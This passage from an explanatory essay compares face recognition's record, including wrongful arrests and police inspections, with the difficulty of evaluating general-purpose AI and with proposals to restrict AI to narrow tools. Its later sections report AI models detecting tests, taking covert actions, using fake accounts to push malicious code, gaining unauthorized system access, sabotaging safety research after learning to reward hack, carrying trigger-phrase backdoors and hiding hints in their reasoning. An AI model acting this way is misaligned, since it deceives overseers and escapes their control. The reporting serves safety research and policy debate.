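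Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. Her lawsuit alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and didn't fit the description of the woman in the surveillance video. It also alleges that he didn't disclose that the search had used the photograph on the fake ID instead of the video. A fake ID can carry anyone's photograph, so even a correct match to that photograph would not have shown that Lipps was at the bank.

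No court has decided yet whether these allegations are true. But the bank records that freed Lipps covered a period before her arrest, so investigators could have looked for them first.

### More than a dozen arrests

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, most of them of Black people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported more than a dozen.

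The next table describes four other arrests. The accounts come, in order, from the Federation of American Scientists, CBS News, ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), and Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. The fourth is a British case.

| Person arrested | Evidence against the match |
|---|---|
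| Porcha Woodruff | She was eight months pregnant, and the carjacking suspect on the surveillance footage was not |
| Richard Dillon | He told police that he had been more than 300 miles away |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | He later showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent check |
| Alvi Choudhury | He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of a burglary 100 miles away |

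In at least three of these cases, the contrary evidence was available when police made the arrest. Dillon's case is the most worrying for anyone who expects an investigator to correct the software. His alibi should have made police doubt the match, but they used the match to challenge his alibi.

The count of wrongful arrests is a minimum, because a case enters it only if someone finds out that police used face recognition and the accused person is cleared. No one can convert the count into an error rate, because no national total of arrests resulting from face recognition exists. New York's police made 2,878 such arrests in the first five years they used it, but that figure covers only one city and doesn't show how many of those people were guilty.

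### A rule on paper

According to Osorio's complaint, police in Florence, Kentucky, already had a policy that face recognition could supply leads but couldn't establish identity on its own. A detective there still obtained a warrant for Osorio's arrest in 2024, and Osorio went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year.

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. ID Tech reports that, in the judge's view, the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also found "good reason" to think that the detective wouldn't have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

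At this stage of the case, the judge has denied the detective qualified immunity, a doctrine that often protects officials from being sued. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the case go ahead. If other courts agree with it, officers will have a personal reason to look for more evidence. The ruling also shows a weakness in warrant review, since a judge can't question a face match that the application doesn't properly explain.

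Shops may have even fewer checks. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, threw some out and searched an 11-year-old girl. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The Federation of American Scientists says regulators noted that Rite Aid lacked adequate safeguards before it deployed the system, and that there were more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

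Rite Aid left the decision to approach a customer to its employees, but it had trained them poorly and given the system low-quality photographs. It had also installed the system disproportionately in non-white neighborhoods, so customers there faced more of its mistakes regardless of the algorithm's error rate for each group.

### What the British inspectors found

Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 Britain's police inspectorate encouraged forces to make fuller use of face searches. The following year, it inspected how forces were using them. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarizes the findings, published in November.

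Police ran 291,341 searches of existing images in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. In about 215,000 searches, therefore, someone had to decide whether the software had found the right person. The inspectors said that in some cases officers "placed excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks".

The inspectors also found that police didn't always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Missing records make it harder for the accused to challenge a match, and they prevent the police from learning how often their reviewers are wrong.

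The data protection regulator found similar gaps when it audited police forces. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, forces met the expected standards in some areas, but compliance was "inconsistent overall". The regulator called for clearer senior oversight, better training and proper records of where images came from.

Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Each one increases the chance that the software will return an innocent person. Choudhury's photograph was in the system only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police photographed him again at his second arrest, and he fears the new photograph will lead to a third.

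The inspection found excessive reliance in some cases, but the published summary doesn't give the share, and the finding doesn't show that human review is useless. Some officers weren't following established training and procedures, which undermines the assurance that these protect the public.

### What police say they gain

Police argue that face recognition helps them find dangerous people they would otherwise find late or never. A study by South Wales Police found that identifying a suspect typically took minutes with face recognition and around 14 days without it. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), the technology also helped the same force arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. He was jailed for life in 2021.

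Searches can also help victims. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Home Office reports that a pilot of live face recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Some of the suspects were wanted for rape or kidnapping. Overall crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier, but the cameras may not explain the drop, because the department doesn't compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras.

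These benefits are a good reason to keep using face recognition, but they don't measure how often people act on a wrong match. Arrest counts may include people who are never convicted, and lists of successes leave out the failures. Live cameras have one advantage over database searches, which is that an officer can ask the person for identification on the spot and perhaps clear up a mistake within minutes. After a database search, the person may be far away, as Lipps was when she was more than a thousand miles from the people investigating her.

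A new legal code of practice will set rules for police forces, and the government's planned watchdog could seek a court injunction against forces that break them. This could bring some of the advice that officers now ignore closer to an enforceable limit.

### One match, two police departments

According to Lipps's lawsuit, police in neighboring West Fargo also considered the face recognition results and judged them insufficient on their own to support charges. If that is right, two departments had the same match and only one acted on it, so the algorithm's error rate can't explain the difference.

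People therefore need to characterize the algorithm together with its users and the rules they follow. Testers can report an FPIR for the algorithm alone with some confidence, but to characterize the whole system they would need to know how many innocent people the software returns as possible matches, how many of them reviewers accept, and how many of those the police then question, arrest or charge.

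Scotland has published limited data on this. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, or about 2 percent. Of these, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from a database used to investigate child sexual abuse.

This 2 percent is the share of searches with evidence of a match or lead, while the 74 percent in the later inspection is the share in which the software proposed somebody. The two figures also cover different forces and periods, so comparing them doesn't show that reviewers reject nearly all false candidates. Some correct matches may have gone unrecorded in Scotland, and some of the 81 may have been wrong.

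No public record covers a large sample of police searches from the first photograph to the outcome, so nobody can give an error rate for police face recognition as a whole. This is true even when the algorithm police use is among the most thoroughly tested AI systems.

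## How general-purpose models compare

Face recognition has turned out to be hard to characterize and harder to bound. But narrow systems could still be easier than general-purpose models, which may be even harder to characterize and bound. Face matching is a good place to start the comparison because both kinds of system can attempt it.

### Matching the same faces

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether 27 general-purpose models that accept images could tell if two photographs showed the same person. In each of the six standard collections used, half the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Nine of the 27 models averaged within one percentage point of that.

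The next table compares the best general-purpose model, Qwen2-VL-7B, with a specialist face recognition model.

| Photographs | General-purpose model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| One face from the front, one from the side | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Pictures taken 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Average of all six collections | 81.1% | 97.3% |

The general-purpose model was less than seven points behind on ordinary photographs but 32 points behind on pictures taken decades apart. *Face-Human-Bench* (2025) had similarly found that general-purpose models were close to a specialist on easy pairs but poor at matching faces across ages and head angles.

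Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not test commercial models because of their licenses, and newer models do better than the ones they tested. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026), Google's open model Gemma missed 6.9 percent of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in 1,000, close to the 6.1 percent for the specialist model AdaFace. But at an FMR of one in 10,000, Gemma missed 21.4 percent, while AdaFace still missed 6.1 percent. Border agencies may want an FMR of one in a million, which the leading specialist algorithms can provide.

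Part of the reason may be that general-purpose models give coarse scores. Suppose a model rates similarity in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and of 10,000 pairs of strangers, five score 95 and none scores higher. An operator who wants at most one false match in 10,000 has to set the threshold at 96. If a fifth of the genuine pairs scored exactly 95, the system will miss that fifth.

Results for general-purpose models also vary by group and by test. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) found that Google's Gemini judged 94.5 percent of pairs correctly for both Black women and white men, but only 80.1 percent for Asian women. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the best model's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same) was 5 percent on one collection and 29 percent on another. The first collection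 averaged about 20 images per template and the second fewer than four, so the models had more comparisons to average on the first.

Specialized models clearly make fewer mistakes than general-purpose models when matching faces. But testers measured both kinds with the same photographs and error rates, so a general-purpose model is no harder to characterize on this task. It is harder to characterize and bound everything else the model can do.

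### Right answers and an open list of uses

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably general-purpose models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Even for these questions, establishing correct answers to score the models against took a lot of work.

The team wrote 315 sets of questions, each with one basic question and four close variants. They dropped 64 sets because fewer than three out of four people solved the basic question. The questions were meant to be simple and have short answers, but when the team audited the remaining 251 sets, they threw out 115, almost half, for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong official answers or variants that changed the task. Many real uses of a chatbot, such as drafting a contract or comforting a friend, have no official answer.

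General-purpose models also have no fixed list of uses. The final exam covers 20 kinds of task, which the team developed partly from social media posts about models' silly mistakes. Users had found those mistakes before the team wrote questions about them. A good score on the exam may be little evidence of how a model will do on the next kind of task a user thinks of.

Human intuition is not a very good guide to which jobs a model can be trusted with. The kinds of task that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. Models almost always solved logical deductions, which gave people the most trouble, but counting objects was among the models' worst tasks.

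### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The team used the six answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 86 percent, and the worst of the 18 scored 19 percent.

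Some of this drop is just arithmetic. If a model is right with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance of 16 correct answers is

p^16

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly on all 16 attempts (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It actually did so for 92.4 percent, because it tended to fail the same few questions every time and get the rest right every time. This helps testers, who can find and list errors that repeat.

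Other models were less predictable. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A fixed version of face recognition software normally gives the same two photographs the same score every time, so its testers don't face this second kind of error.

Small changes to a question cause more trouble. A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted whether it would fail close variants. In one set of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers in the set. A tester who used only the other three questions would have concluded that most of the models had the skill.

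The team kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these figures aren't error rates for everyday use. They also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. People got 90.8 percent of the basic questions right, but nobody tested them on 16 in a row. If their mistakes were random, they would get all 16 right only about 21 percent of the time.

Mistakes in seeing caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these mistakes than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used a different set of visual tasks and got much worse results in July. The best of six models solved nine of 85 tasks (11 percent), while people solved 96 percent. Newer models may do better, but confirming that would require running the test again.

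Measurements can also go out of date even if the customer changes nothing. During Kelly and colleagues' project, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had tested the first model for its own purposes would have been switched to the second.

### Limits on ability and risk

Drexler argued that people can know the scope of a narrow system's abilities without understanding how it works. Evaluators have to discover a general-purpose model's scope by testing, and success on a task shows only that the model is at least that capable.

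The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR wanted a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. Based on all its evidence, METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, such capabilities were also "getting harder to measure", according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

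Putting an upper limit on the risk from a model is harder still. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers didn't intend, was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

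That last doubt matters a great deal, because a clean result is weak evidence if the test often misses the problem. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a test that never raises false alarms finds nothing wrong:

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance the model is dangerous after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

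NIST knows which pairs are genuine, so it can count how many of them a face matcher misses. Evaluators have no collection of general-purpose models that they know to be dangerous in the relevant way. They can train models to misbehave and check whether their tests detect the misbehavior, but a model that became misaligned by accident might differ from those models.

METR had more access for its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the problem is general: there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months.

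Operators can limit what a model can reach, just as the owner of a face matcher can decide which doors it opens. But these limits can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models were online.

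Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and missed a group of tests that also had internet access. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four.

### Tests that models can recognize

A face matcher gives a pair of photographs the same score in NIST's laboratory as at an airport, unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise. Other narrow software has been programmed to behave differently during tests. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed engine software that detected emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during those tests.

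General-purpose models can often recognize a test without anyone programming them to. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

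*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Special training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned being tested, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this effect explained part of the improvement.

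In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute replayed the scenario, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the change.

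In the replays, Mythos 5 didn't attack less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, so recognizing a test doesn't fully explain bad behavior.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they may not know when they have succeeded. In March, METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened it. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

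### Narrow training and narrow use

Training a general-purpose model for one job may not avoid these problems, because it can also change how the model behaves outside that job. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

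The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something from the original examples about what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code.

In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so it would have looked normal to a tester who didn't know the phrase.

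Later work found the effect in other settings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it by training models, even very small ones, on bad medical or risky financial advice. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 percent of trials. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted on its own.

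OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a pattern inside the model that was linked to the bad behavior. It also found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse the behavior.

A specialist face matcher trained on wrongly labeled photographs would match faces badly, but it couldn't start giving dangerous medical advice, because it can only produce a list of numbers.

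Restricting how people use a general-purpose model doesn't make it a narrow system either. An app that lets GPT-4o answer only "same" or "different" limits the output, and with it much of the harm the model could do, but it doesn't limit what can influence the answer. GPT-4o can read, for example, so writing in the background of a photograph might affect its answer. OpenAI researchers showed in 2021 that CLIP would classify an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Anyone testing the app would have to consider such attacks, as well as the usual problems with light, age and twins.

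### Explanations and corrections

General-purpose models also have advantages. A face matcher returns only a score, such as 0.62, while a reviewer can ask a general-purpose model which features it compared, point out that one photograph is 20 years old and ask it to look again. An operator can change the model's instructions in a sentence, without waiting for a vendor to train a new version. Operators can also combine general models with specialist ones, which Sony and colleagues found can improve face recognition accuracy.

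Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal mistakes. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model had worked out the correct result but then written down a different answer, so anyone reading the reasoning could have caught the error.

Written reasoning also helps people notice deliberate misbehavior. Rein (2026) says in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs, though future models may get better at hiding it.

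But a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases. A confident explanation that two noses match could persuade a police reviewer to accept a false match when a score alone might not.

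Expressions of doubt are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's models hedged in 39 percent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 7 percent for OpenAI's. Hedging would be a useful warning if the models did it less when they were right, but the team didn't check the correct answers for hedging.

The table uses face recognition, a favorable case, as the example of a narrow system.

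| Question | Face recognition algorithm | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a right answer to count against? | Almost always, except in cases such as morphs | For some tasks, but not for many common uses |
| Is the list of uses closed? | The task is fixed, but the photographs, gallery and threshold vary | No |
| Do results hold across repeats and small changes? | Repeats normally give the same score, but a new photograph may not | Often, but the best models still fail some close variants, and many models vary between repeats |
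| Can people limit the worst case? | They can limit the kind of output, but not the errors an attacker can cause | They can restrict its access and outputs, but struggle to set an upper limit on its abilities |
| Can it behave differently when tested? | Only if someone programs it to | Yes, and evaluators may not be able to tell |
| Can people question its answers? | No, it gives only a score | Yes, but its explanations may be wrong |

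## Proposals to restrict AI to narrow tools

If general-purpose models are so much harder to bound, governments could forbid the most powerful ones and let companies build narrower tools instead. Several proposals, mainly from people who fear losing control of AI, explain how this could be done. They describe the narrower tools in less detail than the systems they would ban.

### Closing the gates

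In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes AI systems by their autonomy (how far they act without people), generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). Aguirre would bar any system that has all three at or above top human level. Governments would measure and cap the computing that companies use to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems could avoid this strict liability.

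According to a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, systems with only one of the properties could stay and are the least problematic. Aguirre's examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Systems with two of the properties could also stay, but managing them would take major effort.

Aguirre says narrow systems may be unreliable because their narrowness can make them fail in unusual cases or leave weaknesses that someone can exploit. Aguirre also thinks a tool can be unsafe without being inherently unsafe, and illustrates the distinction with "a chainsaw, versus a pet tiger".

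### Tiers of proof

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote *On the creation of narrow AI*, is another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and the best-known advocate of "tool AI". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) would turn the three properties into rules:

| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
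| 0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits, in which testers try to make the system fail |
| 2 | Two | Registration | An assessment that bounds the risk of major harm, which regulators must approve |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |

A fourth tier covers any system that takes more than 10^27 operations to train or 10^20 operations per second to run. The institute would ban these systems until countries agree to lift the cap.

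A leading face matcher would probably belong in Tier 1. It is neither autonomous nor general, but it counts as intelligent because it can perform its task as well as human experts. Its developer would need to pass an audit but wouldn't have to report any error rates. The auditors would look inside the software, which NIST's tests don't do.

The requirements get stricter as the evidence gets harder to produce. Quantitative evidence is easiest to get for narrow systems, which aren't required to have it, while a proof is required only for the systems that are furthest from having one. This makes sense if the aim is to match the evidence to the possible harm, because a company that can't produce the evidence can't release its system. But it assumes that the harm from a system with only one strong property is limited enough for an audit without quantitative evidence to be sufficient.

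The institute defines tool AI as AI that people can control with the level of assurance its tier requires, so all tool AI is controllable by definition. This excludes a narrow system that fails its audit and includes even a very general system if somebody proves that it is controllable. The definition sets a goal for engineers, but it isn't evidence that any particular kind of AI can meet that goal.

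*‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (Nextgov, 2024) also describes Tegmark's technical plan. People would write a tool's specifications, and a powerful but untrusted AI would write the code and a proof that it meets them. The proof could remove the need to trust the AI, but people would still have to get the specifications right. They could specify simple rules for when a gate opens, but not what counts as "the same person", so this plan wouldn't produce a face matcher with a guarantee against false matches.

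### Limits on capabilities and computing

In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than people, for at least 20 years. The plan starts with national laws, then adds international institutions to stop rival countries from breaking the arrangement, and then research on how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

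Under this plan, developers would have to bound a system's capabilities before deploying it. A face matcher would pass easily because it can only output lists of numbers and scores. General-purpose models would be much harder to bound. METR, for example, ran out of tasks hard enough to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities. The plan therefore assumes that people can know what a narrow system can do, which is a much weaker assumption than that they can know how often it will make mistakes.

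*A Narrow Path* also proposes a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. This could cover some narrow systems too, such as software that only designs better neural networks.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticized. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, with exceptions for safe AI built for a particular application, such as self-driving cars.

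Computing limits do not affect most narrow systems. According to Aguirre, training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 1/100,000 as much computing as training GPT-4. But the limits become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in just over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). Developers could then match the abilities of today's models trained with 10^24 operations using training runs too small to need approval.

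The research restrictions are meant to prevent this, and they are based on the assumption that research on narrow AI can continue without improving general AI. The history of the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. It came from work on translation, Drexler's favorite example of a bounded task. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed about sevenfold.

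In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly by generality. The ban would cover systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

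The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass Congress. Casar said it wouldn't pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. As Roll Call describes it, that test applies regardless of what else a system can do, so the bill might ban some narrow systems too.

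### A number and a reason to believe it

Aguirre says a guarantee should be a number for the probability of something happening, together with "a reason to believe that number". Other safety-critical industries already work this way, for example by publishing the average time between failures. Aguirre asks for such guarantees to limit what autonomous systems can do, but the same standard is useful for errors. Face recognition meets it for some questions and not for others:

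| Question | Number | Reason to believe it, or why there is no number |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the best algorithm miss a genuine pair of visa and border photographs? | 14 in 10,000, at an FMR of one in a million | NIST counted the misses on photographs it keeps from developers |
| How often do leading algorithms match identical twins to each other? | More than 99% of the time | NIST tested 698 pairs of twins |
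| How often does a search of Britain's police database return only strangers? | None published | The independent test used a gallery about 1/100 of the size |
| How often will an attack that nobody has tried yet succeed? | None | Nobody can list the possible attacks |
| How often does a search lead to a wrongful arrest? | None | No public record follows a large sample of searches to their outcomes |
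| How often will a face matcher copy itself to another computer? | Effectively never | It only produces templates and scores |

Most of the available figures on face recognition describe the algorithm, and few measure what happens to people. The Future of Life Institute's example of a good guarantee is the American requirement that a nuclear plant's risk of a meltdown be below one in a million per year. To estimate the risk of such an accident, engineers must combine the failure rates of many parts and of the people who operate them. For police face recognition, testers have a failure rate for only one part, the algorithm.

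Each number also holds only under certain conditions. The figure of 14 in 10,000 would have been little use to an airport once its passengers started wearing masks. A guarantee would need to state the cameras, kinds of photograph, people, threshold and software version it covers, and somebody would have to check that the airport still met those conditions.

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table can be filled in without running a test. The evidence for its number is what the software is connected to and what it can output.

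### Known failures and limited reach

People who want to restrict AI to narrow tools can give two different reasons, and the record of face recognition affects them very differently.

One argument for restricting AI to narrow tools is that people understand how narrow systems fail and can prepare for it. This argument has some merit, because testers could usually count a failure once they looked for it. But the record weakens it considerably. Testers measured the effect of masks, found KataGo's weakness and checked Britain's police searches for bias only long after people had started using such software.

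A second argument, from limited reach, concerns what a system can do when it fails. A face matcher can't plan, copy itself or resist being switched off, however high its error rate. KataGo does plan, but only its moves in Go, so when researchers discovered its weakness, the only harm was that it lost some games.

Mateusz (2025), in *Bounded AI might be viable*, suggests asking how large an AI system's effects can be and whether anyone can interrupt them, both inside and outside the field where it works. These questions help keep the two arguments apart. A face matcher has almost no effects outside its field, and an operator can turn it off. Its effects within that field can still be severe and hard to reverse, as when Angela Lipps lost her home while she was in jail.

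Aguirre, ControlAI, and Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about effects that spread far beyond any one field, so a narrow tool's poor record in its own field isn't a strong objection to their proposals. But it does count strongly against using those proposals to argue that narrow tools need little testing.

### Dangerous within one field

A narrow system's limited reach is less reassuring when its field is dangerous. Besides biological weapons, Transformer mentions large-scale cyberattacks and helping amateurs build a dirty bomb. A system that helps with these doesn't need to copy itself or make plans, because the person using it can do the planning.

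Mateusz calls a field high-risk if the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. Medical research is one of his examples. A developer might leave politics and psychology out of a drug-design system so that it can't manipulate people, but leaving out the chemistry of toxic substances would make the system worse at avoiding them.

The Future of Life Institute's tiers leave a gap. Software that designs pathogens could be strong only in intelligence, like AlphaFold, and would then face the same requirements as AlphaFold. An audit might stop its release, but its developer wouldn't have to tell anyone before training it, and someone could steal it before the audit. The Sanders–Casar bill handles this case better because its rules depend on what a system can do. Aguirre would address it by restricting which powerful systems developers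 can release to the public, since users can remove a model's safeguards once they have a copy.

Even in a dangerous field, though, narrow software is very unlikely to pursue a harmful goal by itself.

### Many uses and loyal users

A narrow tool can also affect many people if it is widely used. Suppose a shop payment system recognizes customers by their faces and charges the wrong person once in a million payments. With 1,000 payments a day, this happens about once every three years. With 50 million, it happens 50 times a day. Every copy of the software has the same weaknesses, so a trick that works at one checkout would probably work at all of them.

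Wide use also makes software harder to switch off, because the people who rely on it can resist. British police chiefs met such resistance in 2024, when forces objected to a higher threshold for face matching, even though the software itself was fully controllable.

This kind of resistance is much less frightening than an AI that fights its operators. A government can overrule a police force, and even if it does so slowly, the software won't use the delay to prepare. But a plan that relies on being able to turn tools off should specify who will do it and on what evidence.

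### Joining narrow systems together

Aguirre expects combinations of tools to provide much of the benefit of general AI, an idea close to Drexler's collection of AI services. Some of the parts could be black boxes, but none would be close to general human-level AI. Only the combined system would be both general and highly capable, and people could monitor how its parts worked together. Aguirre would have the parts communicate in ways people can understand, even if another format were more efficient.

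Limits on individual tools may not apply to a system that combines them. A city might have software that finds faces in camera footage, a face matcher, a license plate reader and a program that predicts traffic. Together these tools could follow a woman across the city, which none of them could do alone. Mateusz argues more generally that a model's abilities may expand when developers build it into a larger system, or shrink if they add monitoring, and that the whole system's abilities determine its effects.

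A lot depends on what chooses the next step. If programmers write a fixed sequence, the system can only do what the sequence allows. If a general-purpose model chooses which tool to use next, the system can combine them in ways nobody planned. With 20 tools and five steps, there are

20^5 = 3,200,000

possible sequences. Testing each of the 20 tools separately would say little about most of them. The system would also have regained the ability to plan, which the separate tools lacked. For that reason, composition is a more serious challenge to the argument from limited reach than scale or dangerous fields.

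Regulators would also have to decide where one system ends and another begins. In a chapter on governance, Aguirre wants definitions of forbidden development to be as crisp as possible. But a customer could connect permitted tools from two companies over the internet, and a rule that applies only to individual products would not cover the combined system.

Under Aguirre's scheme, a composite that is general and highly capable already has two of the three properties, and human supervision keeps it from having the third, autonomy. The British police inspection found that officers relied too much on possible matches from a single narrow tool, so it would be risky to assume that people will supervise 20 connected tools more carefully.

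### From tools to agents

Supervision also costs money. If an airport checks 30,000 passengers a day and an officer spends 20 seconds reviewing each match, the reviews take about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The airport can save most of that work by automating the decision at the gate.

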